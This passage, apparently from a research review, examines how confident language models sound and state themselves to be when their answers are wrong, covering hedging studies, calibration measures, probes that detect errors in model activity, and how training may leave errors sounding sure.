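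Hu and colleagues describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal". Yet they make a causal claim when they answer the objection that its four types are separate problems. They call a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty accurately the "root" of all four, and they call remedies such as search "patches, not cures". This claim needs evidence that the types rise and fall together. For instance, models that express confidence accurately should also be better at producing random numbers. Post-training seems to worsen several of the types, but that would make post-training the shared cause instead. Hu and colleagues call for a benchmark that measures all four types in the same models, and its results could show whether they have a common root.

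## How confident models are when they are wrong

A wrong AI answer can sound confident without sounding more confident than a right one, so researchers have to measure both. News reports often describe wrong answers as unusually assured. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), for example, refers to inaccurate answers in "polished, hyper-confident language". Researchers have compared the tone and stated confidence of right and wrong answers, mostly on factual questions, sometimes on mathematics problems and hardly ever on simple arithmetic.

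### Hedges in right and wrong answers

Two papers from 2024 shaped this research. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and co-authors found that models seldom express uncertainty and are often overconfident. Yona and co-authors found that the uncertainty a model expresses agrees only moderately with its internal uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues summarise both results and count the hedges that models use when nobody has asked how sure they are.

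Researchers asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. Each question came in two versions, one complete and one without the name it depended on. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or somewhere in between.

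Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 |
| Right answers | 72 | 579 |

Wrong answers therefore did not sound exactly like right ones, since they contained a hedge more than twice as often. But the difference is of little use to a reader. Someone who checked only the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors and miss the other 390. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC depends on the difference between the two shares:

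AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, because they used all three levels of wording. Either figure is only slightly better than guessing.

The incomplete questions are a harder test because answering one requires guessing what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of them and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, only 27 stated an assumption about the missing name or noted that something was missing.

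Some features of the study probably make the models sound firmer than they otherwise would. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which discourages hedging. The raters also put "likely" in the middle category with plain statements, so an answer such as "likely the Apache" counted as unhedged. The raters' agreement on tone was only 0.498 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reached 1 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

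Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. Kim and colleagues invited models to say "I don't know" and found that the prompt can matter even more than the model. A figure for how often models hedge their errors therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

Even when a model hedges, readers may learn little from the hedge. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. If a model is right in 80% of the answers where it writes "fairly certain", the phrase has a confidence of 80%. Such phrases would help readers if their confidence stayed about the same across subjects and was higher for stronger phrases. The study found the phrases an unreliable guide to accuracy, though it looked only at fairly brief answers.

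### The claim of 34% more confident language

A more specific claim circulating online is that models are 34% more likely to use words such as "definitely" and "certainly" when they are wrong than when they are right. Yaseen's *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong* repeats the figure without naming a study, and no published study seems to contain it. The same post later says that models deliver a true sentence about Paris and an invented court ruling in the same way, which implies that they sound equally confident in both cases, not more confident when wrong.

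The count by Sadi and colleagues does not settle the matter, because emphatic words and hedges could both be more common in wrong answers. Wrong answers in this study were usually plain statements, and only 2.1% of them, or about 11, were assertive. If 1.6% of right answers were assertive, wrong answers would be roughly 34% more likely to contain an emphatic word, but readers would hardly ever see one in either.

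### Stated confidence in wrong answers

Asking a model for a probability avoids having to interpret its wording, but small models tend to give nearly the same number every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B a set of 1,000 trivia questions and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The model answered 57.2% of the questions correctly but stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7%. Its AUROC was 0.554 because right and wrong answers usually received the same confidence or nearly the same.

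Llama 3 8B varied its stated confidence slightly more. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five sets of factual questions before giving it any special training. Its confidence averaged about 93% on right answers and 84% on wrong ones. It was right only about a third of the time, and most of its high-confidence answers were wrong. Half of its wrong answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more.

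Larger models also state high confidence in many of their errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question-answering agents built on models from six AI companies. In the harder "buried" condition, under the original scoring, the agents stated a confidence of 80 or higher out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%), and below 50 for only 15. After a provisional review of the scoring, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share of those wrong answers given with high confidence fell to about 50%. When OpenAI's model stated a confidence of about 98, it was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

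A share like 72% shows that agents are often confident when they are wrong, but it doesn't show whether they are more confident when they are right. If the same agents had stated a confidence of 80 or higher for 99% of their right answers, a score below 80 would still be a useful warning of an error.

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer it seems to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In the other, the same answer appeared in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways:

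- From the probability of "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, confidence was 16 percentage points higher on average for the model's "own" answer.
- When the model stated a percentage, the gap was 18 points.
- When it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points.

The answers were identical, so their correctness cannot explain the gap. The gap varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Presenting a model's answer as the user's also improved calibration on average, by all three methods. Most studies of stated confidence ask a model about an answer labelled as its own, so some of the overconfidence they find may come from the label.

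In two studies, models' hedging phrases were generally better calibrated than their stated percentages. Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found stated percentages the worst calibrated. Hedging phrases, which they converted to probabilities using people's ratings, did somewhat better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that phrases had a lower calibration error than percentages in five of the six models they tested in the ordinary chat format.

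### Trivia and mathematics in the same models

None of these results compares factual questions with calculations. The closest study is *Beyond Calibration*, in which Sahil Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

For each question, the model first estimated its chance of answering correctly, after being told not to solve the problem yet. It then answered with written reasoning. Finally, it saw the question again with its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

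| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

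GPT-5.4's confidence after answering was clearly worse calibrated on mathematics than on trivia, with an ECE of 0.315 against 0.194. But it separated right answers from wrong ones better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.751 against 0.606, so it was more useful there for deciding which answers to check.

Claude's results have the same pattern, but the differences between trivia and mathematics are within the margins of error. The clearest change was between Claude's confidence before and after it attempted the mathematics problems. Beforehand, its confidence predicted which ones it would get right no better than chance, but afterwards the AUROC was 0.791.

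Writing out an answer did not always help. On the logic puzzles, Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell. Its Brier score after answering was 0.456, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating "50%" every time. Kale suggests that long reasoning sometimes produces false certainty.

By this measure, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in both models, though only weakly for GPT-5.4 on trivia. Results also differed between the two kinds of question, at least for GPT-5.4. Neither finding fits the idea that models are equally confident whether right or wrong and whatever the subject.

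Kale capped every reply at 450 tokens, or roughly 300 English words, which makes the mathematics results harder to trust. The limit is ample for trivia, but written reasoning on a non-trivial mathematics problem could easily exceed it. An unfinished answer would probably count as wrong, and a model that saw its own unfinished answer would have good reason to state low confidence. Some of the higher AUROC on mathematics could therefore come from detecting cut-off answers, which is much easier than detecting mistakes.

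The margin of error for Claude on mathematics is also puzzling. Kale gives Claude's Brier score as 0.140 ± 0.047. Each squared error lies between 0 and 1, so with that average and 500 answers, the margin could hardly be larger than 0.03. The wider margin suggests that the calculation used only about 200 answers. The length limit might have cut off many replies before they gave an answer or a number that software could read, but this is a guess.

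### Invented facts and failed reasoning

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers into three groups, and they agreed closely, with a score of 0.92 out of 1. Confidence was highest for errors with invented facts or entities, or misused theorems, averaging 83.7% before the model answered and 75.8% afterwards. It was lowest for reasoning failures, with knowledge gaps in between.

The definitions of the groups weaken this as evidence that models are more confident in false facts than in wrong calculations. A slip in a calculation would normally count as a reasoning failure, and an invented birthday as invented knowledge. But an error counted as invented knowledge only if the model "confidently generated" it, and as a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or hedged between alternatives. Sorting errors partly by how confident they sound tends to produce groups with different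 confidence. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 had written "3 July or 15 June, I am not sure", the annotators could have put the false birthday in the lower-confidence knowledge-gap group because of the hedge.

The definition of the reasoning group has no such wording, so the low confidence in that group may be more informative. But the group probably contains many mathematics and logic answers, which were the most likely to hit the length limit. The groups also mix questions of different difficulty, so a model might state lower confidence in its reasoning failures simply because the problems looked harder.

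Kale found no significant difference between the groups in how much confidence changed from before to after answering. The groups differed in their level of confidence, and most of that difference was already there before the models began to answer.

### Whether difficulty explains the differences

A model can look overconfident on mathematics because it handles mathematics badly or because the particular problems were hard. A second test gave nearly the opposite result from GPT-5.4's, with much easier problems. For *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions came in four groups of 50:

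- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- precise calculations
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

One calculation is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Rounding the root to 29.445 first changes the digit to 5 and the answer to 107.

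Nearly all the models had high accuracy and well-calibrated confidence on the calculations. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that did badly in every group. It was most overconfident on the spatial puzzles and on a test of factual recall, the words from books. So models are not generally worse calibrated on calculations than on facts.

A model can be well calibrated on easy questions and still be no less confident when it is wrong. If it gets 48 of 50 calculations right and states 96% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated but just as confident in its two errors. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not report AUROC for the calculations, which would have indicated whether confidence was lower on the errors, although a handful of errors among 50 questions would have made the figure very rough. The multiple-choice format may also have helped calibration, because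 a result that matches none of the options gives the model evidence of a mistake.

The strongest evidence that question difficulty affects how well models' confidence matches their accuracy comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On the science and reading comprehension questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

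These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers also built a test that changes only the difficulty. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, when the actual probability was 92.0%.

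Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by only about half as much as it should have. A straight line through those two results gives

confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × accuracy

Suppose a model followed this line on other tasks. At 40% accuracy on mathematics, it would state about 51% confidence, 11 points too high. At 80% accuracy on trivia, it would state about 74%, 6 points too low. It would seem overconfident on mathematics and underconfident on trivia, even though its confidence depends on accuracy in the same way for both.

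Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and also find it in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy falls directly but confidence falls only partly, so a hard test tends to produce overconfidence and an easy one underconfidence.

Overconfidence grew much less with difficulty in the models that reason in writing before answering. It rose by an average of 0.17 points for each extra percentage point of difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary chat models. A value of 1 would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, was at 0.996. Current models are more like the reasoning models, so their overconfidence may grow less as questions get harder.

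Results for Llama 3 8B show the same insensitivity among factual questions. The table uses the figures that Guo and colleagues give for the model before special training:

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.9% | 86.6% |
| Natural Questions | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| HotpotQA | 35.7% | 85.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% | 82.3% |
| MuSiQue | 12.1% | 80.9% |

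Accuracy fell by more than 50 points from the first set to the last, but the model's confidence in its wrong answers fell by only about 6. Whether facts or mathematics appear to cause more overconfidence could depend on whether a set of mathematics problems is compared only with TriviaQA or only with MuSiQue.

Kale reports similar evidence for the two newer models. Native speakers of Marathi wrote 201 questions about local events in Maharashtra, India. GPT-5.4's confidence after answering had an ECE of 0.287 on these questions, compared with 0.194 on English trivia. Claude's ECE was 0.255, compared with 0.077. Translating the trivia into Marathi made much less difference, so the language was probably not the main cause. For Claude, ECE differed far more between trivia and local questions than between trivia and mathematics, even though trivia and local questions are both factual. Kale notes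 that the local questions also differed from the others in ways besides being local.

Difficulty alone does not explain overconfidence. The unknowable questions in *Confidence Bench* are as hard as questions can be, but the better models were slightly underconfident on them because they usually stated 25%, the chance of a correct random guess among four options. The wording of a question about a kiosk on a particular day shows that a model is unlikely to know the answer, while the wording of an ordinary trivia question doesn't show whether the fact is in the model's parameters. Overconfidence may therefore depend on whether a model can recognise that a question is difficult.

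GPT-5.4's AUROC may have been higher on mathematics than on trivia because the mathematics problems varied more in visible difficulty. Such variation would improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones if the model gave lower numbers to the problems that looked harder. Making every question harder by the same amount would not by itself have this effect. To test this explanation, researchers would need sets of factual and mathematical questions with the same average accuracy and a similar spread of difficulty. Neither Kale nor ffrench-Constant and colleagues matched their sets in this way, and the tests by Michael and colleagues included no mathematics. For now, difficulty seems to explain most of the differences in calibration better than subject does, but the difference in AUROC remains unexplained.

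### Tests on plain sums

None of the mathematics questions in these studies is plain arithmetic. The calculations in *Confidence Bench* come closer than Kale's problems, but they involve several steps, square roots and a choice of four answers. No published study seems to have compared current models' stated confidence in plain arithmetic with their stated confidence in facts.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The addition questions, such as 14 + 27, had 24 levels of difficulty, which depended on the number of digits and how the numbers were written. The researchers trained the model mainly on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers, such as naming two numbers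 that add up to 25.

GPT-3, which the researchers had trained to report its confidence, stated probabilities that matched its accuracy fairly well. But it was so weak at arithmetic that it got nearly every question of some types wrong. A model can do well on such a test by learning which types of question it usually fails, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within a type. Someone checking a sum wants to know whether that particular answer is right. The results also don't show what confidence a model would state without this training.

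Repeating the test with current models would be difficult because they make so few mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors in Mohsenvand's test all came in the 40 longest sums, those with 300 or 1,000 digits. At that rate, collecting 50 wrong answers would take nearly 700 such sums. Making the models answer without written reasoning would produce errors on shorter numbers, but most people don't use them that way. Researchers would also need factual questions that the same model gets wrong equally often.

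It is unknown whether models state less confidence in a 300-digit sum than in a two-digit one, or whether their confidence drops when a sum contains many close carries, the columns that cause many of the errors. Because the length of a sum is visible in the question, a model could state less confidence in longer sums just by having learned that they are hard. Stating less confidence in sums with many close carries would require the model to detect something about its own calculation.

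Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that older open models often predicted the first digit of a product correctly and with high probability, even without written steps. The last digit should be easier, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For 12,347 × 45,678, it must be 6, since 7 × 8 = 56. Yet on products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of only 13%, barely above the 10% expected from picking a digit at random. Supplying all the earlier digits of the correct product raised that probability to 43%, and raised Mistral 7B's from 22% to 55%. The printed answer doesn't show which digits the model predicted with high probability and which were close to guesses.

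## What models register about their own errors

When a model states a wrong answer without hedging, its internal activity can still differ measurably from when it is right. Researchers have found such differences for both false facts and wrong sums. But the signs of error vary between kinds of question, and models often make little use of them.

### Claims that a model rejects when asked again

Early evidence came from asking models about their own errors in a new conversation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number was prime or whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university. The models usually answered "yes" or "no" immediately and then wrote an explanation to match.

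GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. In the same kind of check, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers called the problem "snowballing" because one wrong word at the start led the models to make further false claims to support it.

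The right reply to each follow-up question was to reject the claim, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised both figures. Both models are also old, and a current model that reasons before answering doesn't have to commit to an answer in its first word. The experiment cannot show whether anything inside GPT-4 marked the claim as false while the model was writing it, because that requires looking at the model's internal activity.

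### How a probe is trained

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers that represents the token and its context, and turns it into a new list. To train a probe that detects errors, researchers follow four steps:

1. They ask the model many questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong.
2. For each reply, they record the numbers at one layer and one token.
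3. They fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from those numbers, using part of the data.
4. They test the classifier on the rest.

A simple probe calculates

P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the recorded activity, w and b are values set by the fitting, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change.

The choice of token from which an error signal is read matters a great deal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely, so the answer might be the word "Hartford" in the middle of a long sentence about Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC of several error signals for Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the models they tested.

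| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The probe at the answer was clearly the best on both kinds of question. Its lead over token probability was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with scores of 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia and 0.95 against 0.89 on mathematics.

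A high probe score does not prove that a model detects its own errors. If a model usually gets questions about obscure songs wrong, a probe could score well just by picking out questions about songs. The probe at the end of the question must rely on cues like this, since the model has not answered yet.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues makes that explanation less likely for the probe at the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. All 30 answered the same question, so the probe had to tell the answers apart. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, including on questions the model usually got wrong and only occasionally got right.

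Even if a probe finds a genuine sign of error in a model's activity, that sign may have no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes too.

### Signs of error in sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit sums such as 327 + 471. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, which writes one digit at a time. They examined its internal activity at the equals sign, just before it answered, and focused on the hundreds digit, where it made most of its errors.

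One probe learned to identify the digit the model was about to write, and another the correct digit. The model got half of the 800 sums wrong, so the two digits often differed. In the last few layers, each probe was right more than 90% of the time. If the model was about to answer 699 to 347 + 252, for instance, the probes could usually identify both the wrong 6 and the correct 5 from its activity.

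When the two probes disagree, the answer is probably wrong. Most of the error detectors built on this idea were more than 90% accurate, as was one trained directly on right and wrong answers. Guessing would have been 50% accurate.

The probe for the correct digit might have learned to add the numbers itself, since both are in the prompt. To test this, Sun and colleagues looked at an early layer, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could add from those digits alone, it should have found the correct total there, but the total became readable only in much later layers. They think the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the model fails to use fully.

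The detector trained directly on right and wrong answers might have learned something simpler, such as how to recognise close carries, which would be enough to predict many errors. Its warnings would still be useful, but they would not use any information about the correct answer.

The detectors also worked on additions inside word problems, where they were about 85% accurate without further training. In a final test, one detector flagged 200 of 685 such steps, and 178 of those were wrong. Software then prompted the model to retry each flagged step, with a warning that it looked suspicious. With the best wording, the small model corrected only 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%).

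A second small model, Phi-3, gave consistent results, and so did subtraction. The researchers did not test multiplication or division.

### Why a model may fail to check a sum

The correct total becomes readable only in late layers, which may explain why small models overlook errors in sums they can do. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models short word problems that each involved adding two single-digit numbers, along with worked solutions, and asked whether each solution was valid.

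Some solutions contained a miscalculation, such as "5 + 8 = 16". Others calculated correctly but stated a different number in the conclusion, such as 16 apples after a sum of 13. On the miscalculations, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 99% for a version of the same model trained for mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B scored 88% and Phi-3 Mini 90%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then estimated which connections inside each model affected its verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it. Many of these involved what they call "consistency heads", components in the lower and middle layers that make surface-level comparisons of the numbers in a solution. Such a comparison can catch a 13 followed by a 16 without doing any addition, but it should be much less useful when the same wrong total appears in both places.

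The models did most of the addition in higher layers. A model runs its layers in order, so a total computed in a high layer comes too late for a middle layer to use at the same token. Adding activity from higher layers to lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. This is stronger evidence than the location of the components alone, because it shows that the missing information had limited error detection.

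This explanation applies to a model that judges a sum immediately. If the model first redoes the sum in writing, the total becomes part of the text and is available to every layer. Current reasoning models can do this, so they may not have the same weakness.

### Separate signals for facts and mathematics

Sahil Kale, who compared stated confidence on trivia and mathematics in GPT-5.4 and Claude, also tested whether probes could do better than stated confidence. For *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), he used five open models with up to 32 billion parameters and three question sets each for facts, mathematics and logic. The probes read the models' activity at the end of a prompt that asked for their confidence. After the models had answered, the best probes differed from stated confidence as follows:

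| Questions | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |

Judging by expected calibration error (ECE), the probes found much more unstated information about facts than about mathematics. But comparing the probes with the stated percentages on ECE favours the probes, because Kale trained them on answers marked right or wrong and did not adjust the percentages in the same way. From this training, a probe learns roughly how often the model is right, which is enough to correct general overconfidence.

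Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Wired for Overconfidence* how large this effect can be. They used answers marked right or wrong to fit a simple formula that adjusts Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence. On one set of factual questions, the formula reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.568 to 0.008 without using any of the model's internal activity.

AUROC is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the order of the numbers, which rescaling does not change. By that measure, the probes' advantage was almost the same for facts as for mathematics, though their own average AUROC was higher on facts (about 0.76) than on mathematics (0.67).

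The 0.67 is far below the 0.92 and 0.95 that Orgad and colleagues found on mathematics with older models. The questions were different, but the choice of token may also have contributed to the gap. The score of Orgad's probe for Mistral fell from 0.92 to 0.74 when it was applied to the end of the reply instead of the answer, and Kale's probes used an even later token.

A signal learned on facts also works poorly on mathematics. Kale trained a second kind of predictor, which uses a model's activity before it answers to estimate the after-answer probe's output. These predictors carried over to new question sets of the same kind, such as from one set of factual questions to another, but results were inconsistent between different kinds, such as facts and mathematics. Kale ran this test only on the before-answer predictors.

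Orgad and colleagues found much the same with after-answer probes on ten question sets. A probe trained on one set often had an AUROC above 0.5 on another, but it rarely did better than token probability, which needs no training. The exceptions were mainly pairs of sets that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The scoring was also generous because it counted a reversed signal as a success, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

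These results suggest that models have several separate signs of error and no general one, so a detector trained on trivia may not catch wrong sums. Detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on bare sums also worked on word problems, but both tasks were addition.

### How a model produces a stated confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model could work out a reply on the spot or use something it had already computed. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

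Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose a phrase from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A model can use only the text up to the current token. At the line break, therefore, nothing in the prompt has revealed that a request for confidence is coming. The researchers found this sequence:

1. The model processes the answer.
2. At the line break just after the answer, it gathers information from the answer's tokens, mostly in layers 22 to 28 of its 62 layers.
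3. The activity at the line break then holds an estimate of confidence.
4. At the last token of the prompt, the model retrieves that estimate, mostly in layers 30 to 36.
5. The final layer turns it into a phrase or a number.

The researchers tested the sequence by changing the model's activity. In one experiment, they replaced the activity at the line break after a high-confidence answer with the activity from the same place after a low-confidence answer. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activity between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect.

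Another experiment replaced the model's activity at the answer's tokens with averages, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. Probes could also detect from that next token whether the answer was correct, so the information was there, but the model did not use it for its rating.

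The researchers also stopped the last token of a short prompt from receiving information directly from certain earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. In a longer prompt, blocking this direct route made no difference, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The line break therefore seems to be an important store of confidence, but not the only one.

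The stored estimate contains more than token probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activity at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

Gemma's stated confidence is a richer signal than the average token probability, but it was less accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with about 0.75. Some of the additional content may be useful, but some could be bias.

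The researchers repeated the main experiments on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems that go beyond simple arithmetic. Gemma solved 40.2% of them. Restoring or swapping the activity at the line break again changed its stated confidence. Gemma therefore seems to produce its ratings in a similar way for facts and mathematics, even if the signs of error behind them differ. The ratings may still be more accurate for one than for the other.

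In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about confidence built up during the written reasoning and was strongest at its end. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, presumably because the model could get the same information from the reasoning.

### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* examines what makes models' stated confidence too high. Zhao and colleagues studied two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered a factual question, then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

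For every wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and changed only the model's answer, replacing it with the correct one. They then compared how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones in the two versions. They selected cases where the correct answer made the model much *less* confident and searched for the components responsible for the difference.

In each model, a small group of components in the middle and late layers had most of the effect. Weakening or replacing the output of the top ten while the model stated its confidence brought ECE down sharply. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the best settings gave these results:

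| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.647 | 0.068 |

The gains were smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

Lower ECE did not always make the confidence scores more useful. On PopQA, the setting that gave Llama its ECE of 0.018 had a Brier score of 0.161. A milder setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), probably because it kept more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

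A further test with Qwen2.5 3B shows that these components do not detect whether an answer is true. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with other wrong ones. For example, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect" when the correct answer was "politician", and they replaced "architect" with "priest" and with "board game". On average, such replacements lowered the model's preference for high numbers about as much as the correct answer did. When the researchers used the plausible wrong answers to look for the components, they found the same ten.

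The replacement answers all appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies, so a label showing whose answer it was cannot explain the drop in confidence. In these cases, the model seems to tend towards high confidence in the answer it originally produced, whether or not that answer is true. In other cases, however, the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The study did not test plain sums.

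### When knowledge and self-judgment come apart

A model's judgment of its own ability can also change without becoming more accurate. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. Seeing more of its reasoning made the model more decided, moving the probability of "yes" closer to 0 or 1. This could be good or bad depending on the solution, but the researchers compared these judgments with the model's own final judgment, not with whether the solution was right.

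Fu and colleagues also trained seven models on new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than guessing. A model's knowledge and its ability to judge what it knows are evidently at least partly separate, which fits the "known entity" errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers then trained Qwen on the judgments, AUROC rose to 0.790 and accuracy stayed at about 50%.

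## Why training leaves wrong answers sounding sure

Models often contain signs of an error that their answers don't express. The usual explanation is the way models are trained. The text they learn from rarely hedges, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the people who rate replies may prefer confident ones. Researchers developed this explanation mainly for factual questions, and parts of it fit arithmetic errors less well.

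### Imitating text that doesn't hedge

Someone who writes an obituary normally knows the date of birth, and the author of an arithmetic textbook has checked the answers, so neither has a reason to write "probably". A model trained on such text learns to put a date after "was born on" and a number after an equals sign, without a hedge.

Training text contains hedges, but they reflect what the writer was unsure of. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* points out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse than most people on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. People who write that the answer is 42 are sure of it, so a model that copies their tone will sound sure even when it gets the answer wrong.

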